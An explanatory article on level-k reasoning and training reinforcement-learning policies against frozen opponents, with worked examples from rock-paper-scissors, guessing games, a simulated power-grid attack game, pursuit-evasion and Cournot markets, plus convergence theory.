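# Training Level-k Policies with Reinforcement Learning

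## Games, best responses and levels of reasoning

Level-k training produces programs that play games. A designer picks a simple starting policy, trains a learner to do as well as possible against it, and freezes the result. The designer then trains a second learner against the first, and so on. The idea of levels comes from behavioural economics, where it describes people who think a step or two ahead of others and then stop. The learners are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial, error and reward.

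Anyone who trains an agent (a player, whether person or program) to act among other agents must choose which opponents it practises against, because what it ought to do depends on what the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper wins every round against an opponent who always throws rock, but loses every round against one who always throws scissors. Level-k training provides a way to choose these opponents, but Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* that a policy tuned to one level of opponent may perform poorly against another. The designer also has to decide whether each new learner should face only the latest policy or all the earlier ones as well.

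### Games and policies

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into rewards. Rock-paper-scissors has two players, three actions, and rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most games that interest engineers also unfold over time, and the usual model for these is the stochastic game. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe it as a collection of small games with chance moves between them. At each step the players act and collect their rewards, and the current state and their actions determine how likely each next state is. In a chase, the state might be the positions and speeds of the pursuer and the evader. Players often see only part of the state, so Kalanther and colleagues let each player act on its history, meaning everything it has observed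 and done so far.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent can observe. For example, a policy for rock-paper-scissors could be "throw rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each". The expected reward of a policy is its average reward over the randomness in the game and the players' choices. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and a tie earns 0. Always throwing paper against the rock-heavy policy wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an expected reward of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Against the same opponent, always throwing rock has an expected reward of 0, and always throwing scissors has an expected reward of −1/4.

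For longer games, researchers usually add up the rewards and give later ones less weight:

J(π, σ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the agent's policy, σ is the policies of the other agents, r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at successive steps, and E is the average. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected reward against fixed policies of the other players. Always throwing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy policy. There can be more than one best response. Against an opponent who throws each sign a third of the time, every policy earns 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

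A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to throw each sign a third of the time. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) notes that in such games the equilibrium policy is also the best one to hold against an opponent who best-responds to it. Games with shared interests lack this guarantee. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver following the first equilibrium will crash into a driver following the second.

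Exploitability measures how far policies in a two-player zero-sum game are from equilibrium. It is the amount that best-responding opponents can gain against them:

exploitability of (π, σ) = max J(π′, σ) − min J(π, σ′)

The maximum is over all policies π′ that could replace π, and the minimum is over all σ′ that could replace σ. Both terms are payoffs to the first player. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each could earn 1/4 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1/2 (some papers average over the players, which gives 1/4). At a Nash equilibrium it is zero. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) uses a related criterion for a single policy, calling it ε-approximately Nash if its reward against a worst-case opponent is at most ε below the equilibrium value. The rock-heavy policy earns −1/4 at worst and equilibrium play earns 0, so the rock-heavy policy is ε-approximately Nash only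 for ε ≥ 1/4.

In large games, researchers cannot compute an exact best response, so they train an approximate one, called an exploiter. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) did this for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, in a version without messages between players. The exploiter scored at least 54 percent against the study's baseline policy, compared with an even share of 14.3 percent. This score is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, because the exploiter may have missed a better response. A low score can therefore mean either that a policy is hard to exploit or that the exploiter learned badly.

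### Levels of reasoning

The standard illustration of level-k reasoning is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) shows that the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If the highest number anyone ever chose were positive, two thirds of the average would lie below it, so a player choosing that number could improve their chance of winning by going lower.

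Nagel's model of how people actually approach the game starts with a level-0 player, who ignores what the others may be thinking and picks at random or takes a salient number. Level-0 guesses therefore average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and answers 22.2. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 14.8 at level 3 and about 0.9 at level 10. The guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 as k increases, but no finite level reaches it.

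The group has to be large because each player's own guess moves the average. If the other players average 50, the guess that hits the target is 32.6 in a group of 16 but 28.6 in a group of 3. With two players, the lower number always wins, so no guess does better than 0.

The guessing game also shows that players who reason at a higher level don't always do better. If a newcomer joins a large crowd of level-1 players who all name 33.3, the target is about 22.2, and the crowd misses it by 11.1. A level-2 newcomer hits the target, and a level-3 newcomer misses by 7.4 but still wins. A level-4 newcomer names 9.9, misses by 12.3 and loses to the crowd. A newcomer who plays the equilibrium and names 0 also loses. Real groups are more mixed, but their averages in the laboratory typically fall between 20 and 35, so naming 0 is a poor choice there too.

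Kalanther and colleagues apply the same recursion to games that unfold over time. One player's level-k policy maximises J(π, σₖ₋₁), where σₖ₋₁ is the opponent's level-(k−1) policy, and the opponent's levels are defined in the same way with the players swapped. The recursion defines every policy except level 0, which the designer chooses. Every later level depends on that choice. If level 0 in the guessing game named 100 instead of 50, levels 1 and 2 would name 66.7 and 44.4.

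In this scheme a level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is a strange thing to believe about a crowd. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced the belief with a broader one. Their level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, 0 to k−1. The share of players at level h in the whole population follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

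f(h) = e⁻ᵗ tʰ / h!

The single parameter t is the average number of thinking steps. A level-k player cannot imagine anyone who reasons as far as he does, so he drops levels k and above and rescales the rest to sum to one:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1))

Camerer and colleagues suggest t = 1.5 as a general-purpose guess. At this value, a level-1 player still expects only level-0 opponents. A level-2 player expects 40 percent of opponents to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, which raises its guess in the guessing game from 22.2 to 26.7. A level-3 player expects about 28, 41 and 31 percent at levels 0, 1 and 2.

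Each further step of reasoning requires all the earlier calculations plus new ones, so fewer people should take it. If the ratio of level-k players to level-(k−1) players shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the Poisson formula follows. The model also assumes that players judge the relative sizes of the lower groups correctly but overlook anyone at their own level or above, which combines good information with overconfidence. This assumption keeps the model easy to solve, because each level depends only on levels already worked out. When t is very large compared with k, a level-k player's beliefs put nearly all the weight on level k−1, so the player reasons almost as in the simpler scheme.

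### Learning a best response

A few lines of arithmetic give the best response in the guessing game, but in a chase or a card game a program has to learn it from experience. A reinforcement learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, shifting its policy towards actions that lead to more discounted reward. Many methods keep a value function, which estimates the discounted reward to come from each state, or from each action in each state. This lets the learner prefer an action that gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with high value.

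Q-learning stores such an estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy gradient algorithm (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). It adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can change them.

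Both algorithms are suited to an environment whose rules don't change, and an opponent with a fixed policy provides one. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*. Once the other players' policies are fixed, one can average the game's transition probabilities and rewards over the actions those players would take. This gives a decision problem for one agent, with the opponents treated as part of the environment, and solving it yields a best response.

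If the opponents keep learning, the averages shift and the learner's past experience goes out of date. Suppose a Q-learner has faced only rock and correctly values paper at 1, rock at 0 and scissors at −1. If the opponent then plays only scissors, and each new result moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, the learner loses seven rounds with paper before paper's value drops below rock's. An opponent who kept switching at such points would leave the learner permanently behind. Shoham and colleagues therefore accept plain Q-learning against stationary opponents, but warn that it can fail against adaptive ones.

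Freezing the opponent has a cost, though, which another of their examples brings out. The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player Left or Right, with these rewards (row player's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down pays the row player more whatever the column player does, so it is the best response to every fixed policy. But over many rounds, a column player who adapts will answer Down with Left, and the row player will get 2 each time. A row player who kept choosing Up could teach the column player to choose Right, and would then get 3. A row player trained only against frozen column policies would not discover this, because those policies don't change in response to its play.

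The trained policy is also only an approximate best response. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cautions that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on inferior policies without any sign of failure. In a level-k ladder, each learner trains against the policy learned at the level below, including its mistakes.

### Predicting people and building strong agents

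Researchers study level-k policies with two aims, and do not always state which they are pursuing. One is to predict people, whose reasoning is limited. The other is to produce agents that are strong, meaning they earn high rewards against the opponents they are likely to meet, or robust, meaning they hold up against many kinds of opponents. Shoham and colleagues list five agendas in research on multi-agent learning. They call the two that correspond to these aims descriptive and prescriptive, and complain that authors often conflate such agendas. Rawat finds a similar divide between economics, which has an "inference culture" of understanding the world, and reinforcement learning, which has a "control culture" of acting in it.

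Whether a policy succeeds depends on whether it is meant to model people or to win. A model of people should make the mistakes that people make, so a level-2 policy that guesses 22.2 may be an excellent model even where it loses. For an agent built to win, stopping at level 2 makes sense only if the opponents stop at level 1. Equilibrium doesn't settle what a strong agent should do either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws each sign a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, but Shoham and colleagues point out that such players do not win tournaments. The winner of a 495-entrant contest in Toronto in 2005 credited reading his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues admit that the example is partly a joke, but it correctly shows that a policy nobody can exploit may fail to take advantage of any opponent's mistakes.

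The aims coincide when the other players are people, because predicting them well then earns money. Camerer and colleagues measured this gain by calculating what a player would have earned by best-responding to a theory's forecast, then subtracting what the participants in the experiments actually earned. In five sets of experimental games, a player using the cognitive hierarchy's forecasts would have made between 17 and 71 percent of the gain available to someone who knew exactly how often the others chose each action. A player using Nash equilibrium forecasts would have made at most 39 percent, and in one set would have earned slightly less than the average participant.

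## How the levels are trained, one after another

Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the combination of level-k reasoning with reinforcement learning and called it "level-K reinforcement learning". For games in which every player has the same role, such as cars sharing a motorway, Albaba and Yildiz (2019), in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, give the procedure as a loop, which amounts to this:

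1. Choose a level-0 policy and set k = 1.
2. Put the level-(k−1) policy in every seat except one, and keep it fixed.
3. Put a new learner in the empty seat and train it to earn as much reward as it can.
4. Stop training, freeze the learner's policy and save it as level k.
5. Add 1 to k and go back to step 2, unless k has passed the highest level wanted.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and level 0 is the rock-heavy policy. The first learner finds that paper earns most, so level 1 always throws paper. The second learner faces only paper and settles on scissors. The third faces only scissors and settles on rock. The policy library then has four entries: rock-heavy, paper, scissors and rock. A fourth learner would settle on paper again.

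In this scheme, the level-2 learner never trains against level 0. Albaba and Yildiz mention that a designer can instead train each level to respond to all the lower ones. Another variant trains all the levels in parallel, while they are still changing; *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls this synchronous training.

### Freezing the other players

Lee and colleagues point out that a frozen opponent is, for the learner, just another source of chance, like a die whose odds depend on the state of the game. Averaging over its actions, as Zhu and colleagues describe, leaves a decision problem for one agent. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action a and the opponent takes action b, and let r(s, a, b) be the learner's reward. If the frozen opponent takes action b in state s with probability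 σ(b | s), the learner faces these averages:

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r̄(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) r(s, a, b)

The opponent's action b has disappeared from the left-hand sides, so Q-learning or PPO can treat the result like any other single-agent problem.

For example, suppose an evader turns left at a fork 70 percent of the time, and the pursuer catches it by choosing the same branch. The chance of a catch is then 0.7 if the pursuer turns left and 0.3 if the pursuer turns right. These probabilities stay the same while the evader's policy is frozen.

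Freezing also reduces computation when there are many players. Albaba and Yildiz review traffic models with 125 cars and airspace models with 180 piloted aircraft, where solving for every policy at once would be infeasible. With all but one player frozen, only one policy is unknown at any time.

The opponent may also act on information the learner can't see, such as its own memory of earlier moves. The designer can count that memory as part of the state, so the problem still has only one decision maker, but the learner then sees only part of the state and needs some memory of its own. Kalanther and colleagues used neural networks that carry information from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues gave each player a hand-made statistic that summarised recent events.

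### Two roles, two chains

In a chase, a pursuer can't train against a copy of itself in the evader's seat, because the two roles have different actions and rewards. The designer therefore needs a level-0 policy for each role and gets two chains. With A and B as the roles and the number as the level, they are:

A0 → B1 → A2 → B3 → …

B0 → A1 → B2 → A3 → …

Each level-k policy trains against a level-(k-1) opponent. Training both roles up to level K takes 2K runs, twice as many as in a game with a single role. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) describes the usual order, in which every agent finishes level k before any agent starts level k+1.

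The number of training runs depends on which policies the designer wants. A single level-3 pursuer takes three runs: a level-1 pursuer, a level-2 evader and then the level-3 pursuer. A library of pursuers at levels 1, 2 and 3 takes five, because it also requires evaders at levels 1 and 2. Kalanther and colleagues wanted pursuers that could respond to evaders at levels 0 to 8, so they trained nine pursuers and eight evaders. Each of these 17 runs took 20 million steps of play, for a total of 340 million. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) needs only one chain, which starts with a level-0 human who ignores the robot, continues with a level-1 robot and keeps alternating between human and robot.

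The two chains are independent, so a change to A0 can alter B1, A2 and B3, but not A1 or B2. A1 and A2 belong to different chains, even though they look like successive versions of one player. A1 derives from the designer's level-0 policy for B, and A2 from the level-0 policy for A.

### An attacker and a defender on a simulated power grid

Lee and colleagues wanted to predict how a grid operator (the defender) and an attacker would behave in a situation that was new to both. Their simulated power line connects a substation, a group of customers and a generator. The game begins after the attacker has taken over the generator. At each of 100 steps, the defender can raise or lower the voltage at the substation by one notch or leave it alone, and the attacker picks one of eleven generator settings. The customers' demand varies at random.

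On a scale where the normal voltage is 1, the defender's reward at each step is

R = −((V₂ − 1) / 0.05)² − ((V₃ − 1) / 0.05)²

where V₂ is the voltage at the customers and V₃ the voltage at the generator. The attacker earns 1 at each step when V₂ lies outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05, and otherwise earns nothing. If both voltages stand at 1.02, the defender loses 0.32 and the attacker gains nothing. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and a defender can do badly without the attacker doing well.

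Random play is a common choice for level 0, but Lee and colleagues considered it a poor model of trained operators and wrote a rule for each role instead. The level-0 defender makes the move that brings the average of V₂ and V₃ closest to 1 at the current step, ignoring later steps. The level-0 attacker follows a rule called drift-and-strike. It moves its setting slowly in one direction while the defender compensates, then reverses sharply once it calculates that a reversal would push V₂ far enough from normal.

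Each learner used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and choosing its next action a′ in the new state s′, it updates its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how far each new result moves the estimate. SARSA uses the value of the action the learner actually takes in s′, even if it picks that action at random to explore, whereas Q-learning would use the value of the best action there. Because voltages vary continuously, the values came from a neural network rather than a table. The learners started with high value estimates, which encouraged them to try everything, and explored less as training went on.

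Four training runs produced level-1 and then level-2 policies for both the attacker and the defender. Each policy trained against the opposing role's policy one level below, so the level-2 defender, for example, trained against the level-1 attacker. Lee and colleagues repeated the training for attackers with different amounts of control. The weakest had too little to cause any harm by following the level-0 rule, while the strongest had enough to swing the voltage past both limits.

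When the two level-0 policies met, the defender caused much of its own trouble, because its corrections followed the attacker's drift and brought the line close to its limits just before the strike. The level-1 defender learned not to do this. Against attackers of medium strength, it held the substation voltage constant, slightly above normal, so the drift-and-strike rule had no clear direction. It accepted a small loss at every step to avoid a much larger one later, and scored far better than the level-0 defender.

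The level-1 attacker learned to exploit the level-0 defender's corrections. It swung its setting back and forth in time with them, so that the corrections enlarged the swings. When its moves and the corrections fell out of step, it delayed a move until they were back in time.

The level-1 defender had not encountered this behaviour in training. Against the level-1 attacker, it received little or no more reward than the level-0 defender. It did reduce the reward of medium-strength attackers, because it did not join in the swings and V₂ generally stayed within limits. But it let V₃ go well out of bounds, which lowers the defender's reward without raising the attacker's.

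The level-2 defender did better than the level-1 defender against the level-1 attacker at every strength. It mostly kept still when the attacker was weak, and moved against the rhythm of the swings when the attacker was strong, which damped them. The level-2 attacker did not do visibly better than the level-1 attacker against any of the three defenders. Lee and colleagues suggest that the attacker's policies may have been nearing a fixed point, where further training would change nothing.

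They did not compare any of this with the behaviour of real operators or intruders. They also restrict the model to opponents who have not played each other before, because people who have should form more accurate expectations than a level-k player does.

### Reading a table of payoffs

Researchers usually check a ladder by playing every level against every other and putting the average rewards in a table. For the rock-paper-scissors ladder, the row player's rewards are:

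| | Level 0 (rock-heavy) | Level 1 (paper) | Level 2 (scissors) | Level 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Level 2 | −1/4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The cells just below the diagonal show how each policy does against the opponent it trained on: 1/4, 1 and 1. Each of these should be the highest number in its column. If another row has a higher number, training failed to find a better response that was already in the library. Passing this check doesn't prove that a policy is a best response, because a policy outside the table could do better.

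Each row shows how one policy performs against the others. Level 2 always beats level 1, but it loses on average to level 0 and always loses to level 3, because its training didn't reward it for beating either of them.

In the payoff table for a game with two roles, the rows belong to one role and the columns to the other, and each cell needs two numbers if the game isn't zero-sum. On the power grid, the level-2 attacker should have earned more against the level-1 defender than the level-1 attacker did, because only the level-2 attacker had trained against that defender, but their rewards were about equal. Either the level-1 attacker's policy was already close to a best response to both defenders, or the learning algorithm failed to find a better one. Either explanation fits the payoffs. Even if the first is right, the policies may still change at higher levels, because a level-3 attacker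 would train against the level-2 defender, which behaved quite differently from the level-1 defender.

In Kalanther and colleagues' pursuit game, pursuers trained against a given evader had win rates against it that were 32 percent higher, on average, than those of the other pursuers. The training had therefore produced pursuers specialized against particular evaders.

### What the designer has to choose

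The level-0 policy, which Albaba and Yildiz call the "anchoring level", has the widest effect of the choices the procedure leaves open. It is usually random play, a single action repeated regardless of the situation, or a hand-written rule such as Lee and colleagues' drift-and-strike. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) uses a rule for traffic that brakes when the car ahead is too close and speeds up when the road is clear.

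In rock-paper-scissors, the choice of level-0 policy can change every level above it. If level 0 always throws scissors instead of favouring rock, levels 1 to 3 change from paper, scissors and rock to rock, paper and scissors. If level 0 throws each sign a third of the time, every policy is a best response to it, so the level-1 policy depends on chance and a second run may produce a different sequence of policies. A slight bias in level 0 hardly helps in practice. Against an opponent who throws rock 34 percent of the time and the other signs 33 percent each, paper earns an average of 0.01 a round. The learner would need about 6,700 rounds of paper before the standard error of its estimate fell to 0.01.

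*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes, in discussing tests of language models, that random play and a fixed action also give the level-1 player different tasks. A player facing a known action only has to respond to it, while a player shown 30 random moves has to recognise that they contain no pattern and then decide what to do. This makes "level 1" results hard to compare across studies that use different level-0 policies.

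In longer games, level 0 also determines which situations the next learner encounters. A pursuer could learn little about guarding the route from an evader that moved at random, because that evader would seldom reach its destination. Training against an evader that always took the shortest path would prepare the pursuer only for that path. Kalanther and colleagues combined a path planner with random movement, using ten different weightings.

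Each new learner can start from scratch or from a copy of an earlier policy, which is called a warm start. Albaba and Yildiz started every new driver from scratch, with equal probabilities for all actions. A warm start can save time if neighbouring levels behave alike. But if the copy rarely tries actions that were bad against the previous opponent, it may never learn that they are good against the new one. In a game with two roles, starting A2 from a copy of A1 would also connect two chains that are otherwise separate.

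Training time varies widely. Albaba and Yildiz trained each level of driver for 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, or half a million steps, which took about 20 hours on one computer. Kalanther and colleagues used 40 times as many steps per level. Backhaus, Bent and colleagues returned to the power-grid game in *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013) and trained until the reward per step stopped changing, though a flat reward curve doesn't rule out an inferior policy.

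The situations a learner meets during training can matter as much as how long it trains. Backhaus and colleagues trained seven level-1 defenders that could not be sure whether an attacker was present. The attacker appeared in a different share of each defender's training games, from 1 to 100 percent, and the researchers tested every defender at all seven frequencies. Defenders that had met the attacker in less than 10 percent of their training games performed poorly at every test frequency, because they had too little experience of being under attack to estimate the values of their actions. Those that had met it in 20 percent or more did about equally well. Backhaus and colleagues replaced the learned policy with the level-0 rule in situations that a defender had rarely visited, but the defenders with the least practice still performed poorly.

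How many levels to train depends on what the policies are for. Albaba and Yildiz stopped at level 3 because experiments suggest that people rarely reason further. That limit doesn't apply to a designer who wants strong opponents, but each extra level requires one more training run per role, and the rock-paper-scissors ladder repeats from level 4 onwards.

The last choice is how much randomness to leave in a saved policy. When a learner can see the whole state and its opponent is frozen, it always has a best response that never randomises. Such a policy is easy to exploit, like the level-1 player who always throws paper. It may also follow the same few paths through a long game, so the next learner gets no practice anywhere else.

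One way to keep some randomness is to save a policy that takes its preferred action most of the time and a random action otherwise. If the level-1 player throws a random sign in 30 percent of rounds and paper in the rest, it throws paper 80 percent of the time overall. Scissors remains the best response but now earns 0.7 a round instead of 1. Albaba and Yildiz used a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value:

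P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature T controls the randomness. They lowered T from 50 to 1 during training. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the rule picks the better one 50.5 percent of the time at T = 50 and 73 percent at T = 1. The finished drivers therefore still vary their behaviour, as a model of people should. Kalanther and colleagues instead altered each saved policy by a small, bounded amount before the next learner trained against it. This should discourage the learner from relying on the exact details of one opponent.

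### Lower levels inside one agent

All these methods train the lower levels first and store them as separate policies. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) instead puts the levels inside a single agent, which learns them together while it plays a real opponent. The method is meant to support one decision maker, so it produces one adaptive player rather than a library of policies.

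A level-2 agent of this kind keeps two tables of values. One holds its own values, Q_A(s, a, b), for each combination of its action a and the opponent's action b. The other, Q_B(s, b, a), holds its estimate of the opponent's values. After every step, the agent goes through the following calculations:

1. It observes both actions, both rewards and the new state s′.
2. It updates Q_B as if the opponent were a level-1 player, who predicts the agent's next action from how often the agent has chosen each action in the past.
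3. It works out from Q_B how likely the opponent is to take each action next.
4. It updates its own values, using those probabilities to average over the opponent's next action b′:

Q_A(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q_A(s, a, b) + α [r_A + γ max_a′ E_b′ Q_A(s′, a′, b′)]

A level-3 agent keeps a third table and does one more round of updating, so time and memory grow only linearly with the level. Gallego and colleagues prove that the update converges when the opponent's policy stays fixed. But here the predicted opponent changes at every step, so the agent loses the stable environment that freezing provides. Level 0 also differs in that it is the action frequencies of the agent at the bottom of the chain, rather than a policy written by the designer.

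The agent needs to see the opponent's actions and rewards after each step. When it can't see the rewards, it has to assume them. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in a game with two boxes, one worth 50 to the agent and the other −50. The opponent tracks the agent's recent choices and puts the prize in the box it thinks the agent is less likely to pick. The agent assumed that the opponent's rewards were the exact opposite of its own. An ordinary Q-learner ended up with about −20 a round, a level-1 agent that gave more weight to recent moves broke even, and a level-2 agent earned about 40. The level-2 agent modeled the opponent as a level-1 Q-learner, which was wrong in detail but close enough to be useful.

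Agents trained to a higher level did not always do better. In the same two-box game, a level-3 agent exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it was predicting the moves of a more sophisticated player than the one it faced. Gallego and colleagues also tested their agents in repeated Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to give way and both lose heavily if neither does. Against one standard learning algorithm, the level-1 agent gave way, while the level-2 agent held out and its opponent gave way. Against another algorithm, designed to steer its opponent's learning, the level-2 agent held out again, but so did its opponent, and both received the worst payoff in the game.

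## What theory says about answering only the level below

Each new level requires another training run, so a designer would like to know what repeated runs will eventually produce. The clearest theoretical results assume that every learner finds an exact best response. Under that assumption, a ladder that settles on one policy has reached a Nash equilibrium, but many ladders never settle.

### Where a ladder can stop

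In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and swapping two players' policies simply swaps their rewards. Suppose the training run for level k+1 returns the level-k policy again. Three steps then lead to an equilibrium:

1. Level k+1 is a best response when all the other players use level k, because that is how the designer trained it.
2. Level k+1 and level k are the same policy, so level k is also a best response when all the others use level k.
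3. If every player uses level k, no player can earn more by changing policy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

A ladder can start at an equilibrium and leave it, because the learner may return a different policy that earns just as much. For example, if level 0 is the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors, level 1 may be "always paper". A ladder is certain to stay at an equilibrium only if the equilibrium policy is the unique best response to itself.

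*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* proves a version for games with two roles. If the level-4 policy for role A is the same as the level-2 policy, then A2 and B3 are in equilibrium, because B3 trained against A2 and A4 trained against B3. The comparison has to skip a level, since A2 and A3 belong to different chains. An example from Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. The rewards are (row player's first):

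| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If both level-0 players choose at random, the row player chooses Up, Down, Down and Up at levels 1 to 4, and the column player chooses Right, Right, Left and Left. Level 5 repeats level 1. No pair of fixed choices in this game is an equilibrium, so the row player's repeated choice of Down at levels 2 and 3 is not a sign of convergence.

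When a ladder does converge, level 0 can determine which equilibrium it reaches. If level-0 drivers on a narrow road keep left 60 percent of the time, every higher level keeps left, but if they do so only 40 percent of the time, every higher level keeps right.

### Ladders that go round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 always throws rock, then level 1 always throws paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock again, so the levels repeat with period three. Each level beats the one below it and loses to the one two below. Level 10 throws paper, just like level 1, so the nine training runs after level 1 have gained nothing. This would not show up in the training records, because every learner earns the maximum reward of 1 against its own opponent. One remedy is to train against an average of past policies.

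Schipper and Zhou quote an older example of such a cycle, which the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1928. Sherlock Holmes takes a train to Dover and gets off early, expecting Moriarty to overtake him on a faster train. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and stop at the same station, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on.

If the levels in a two-player game cycle with period two, so that level k+2 is the same as level k, then levels k and k+1 are best responses to each other. They form an equilibrium in which the two players behave differently. In Chicken, a level 0 that gives way produces a level 1 that holds out, a level 2 that gives way, and so on. A player at an even level and a player at an odd level coordinate, but two level-1 players both hold out and get the worst payoff in the game.

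### When everyone else sits at the same level

With more players, a ladder can also fail because the learner corrects too strongly. Suppose n identical firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 120 − Q, where Q is their total output, and production costs nothing. If each of the other firms produces q, a firm that produces x earns x(120 − (n−1)q − x). This is highest at

x = (120 − (n−1)q) / 2

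or at 0 if the formula gives a negative number. At the equilibrium x equals q, which gives an output of 120/(n+1) per firm, or 40 with two firms and 30 with three.

If level 0 produces nothing, then with two firms, levels 1 to 4 produce 60, 30, 45 and 37.5, and output converges to 40 as the level rises. With three firms, level 1 also produces 60, but a level-2 firm faces two level-1 competitors. Their combined output of 120 pushes the price to zero, so the level-2 firm produces nothing. Level 3 produces 60 again, and higher levels keep alternating between 0 and 60.

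Writing q* for the equilibrium output and subtracting it from both sides explains the difference:

x − q* = −((n−1)/2) (q − q*)

With two firms, each level is on the opposite side of the equilibrium from the last and half as far away. With three firms, the distance stays the same, so a ladder that starts at 25 alternates between 25 and 35. With four firms, the distance grows by half at each level. The equilibrium is then 24, and a ladder that starts at 25 goes to 22.5, 26.25 and 20.6, and eventually alternates between 0 and 60.

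Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit Theocharis with proving in 1960 that the equilibrium is stable with two sellers, oscillatory with three and unstable with more. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, extend the analysis to firms with different costs that cannot produce negative amounts. If price falls linearly with output and all firms respond at once, they end up either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of period two. Starting identical firms at different outputs doesn't prevent the cycle, because the gap between any two firms at least halves every round and their outputs soon become nearly equal.

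Level-below training with many agents has the same structure. The learner assumes that everyone else is at level k−1, so any error in that policy appears n−1 times in its training environment. The learner's correction may be right if only one agent makes it, but at the next level everybody does. For example, many drivers might be choosing between two equally good roads. If level 0 takes the first road, level 1 takes the second to avoid the traffic, and level 2 returns to the first. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road.

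Losses can be large when agents of the same level play each other. Three level-1 firms produce 180 in total, so the price is −60 and each loses 3,600, whereas each would earn 900 at equilibrium. Having many players doesn't cause the problem by itself. In the guessing game, the levels converge however many people play, because players respond to the average of the others' numbers rather than the total.

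### Games in which the ladder converges

Level-k play is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in games that are solvable by dominance. An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a random mixture of actions, earns more whatever the other players do. Deleting dominated actions can make others dominated, and a game is solvable by dominance if repeated deletion leaves each player with one action. Schipper and Zhou prove that a level-k action always survives k rounds of deletion. A level-1 action is a best response to level 0, so it can't be strictly dominated. A level-2 action is a best response to an opponent who uses only actions that survived the first round, so it survives the second, and so on. If deletion leaves each player with one action after m rounds, level m and every later level play the equilibrium, whatever level 0 was.

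*Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) illustrates this with an undercutting game. Two players each name a whole number from 1 up to some maximum. A player earns 1 for naming exactly one less than the other, and both earn 1 if both name 1. With a maximum of 10, the first round of deletion removes 10, the second removes 9, and the ninth leaves only 1. If level 0 names 5, levels 1 through 4 name 4, 3, 2 and 1. The slowest ladder starts at 10 and reaches 1 at level 9.

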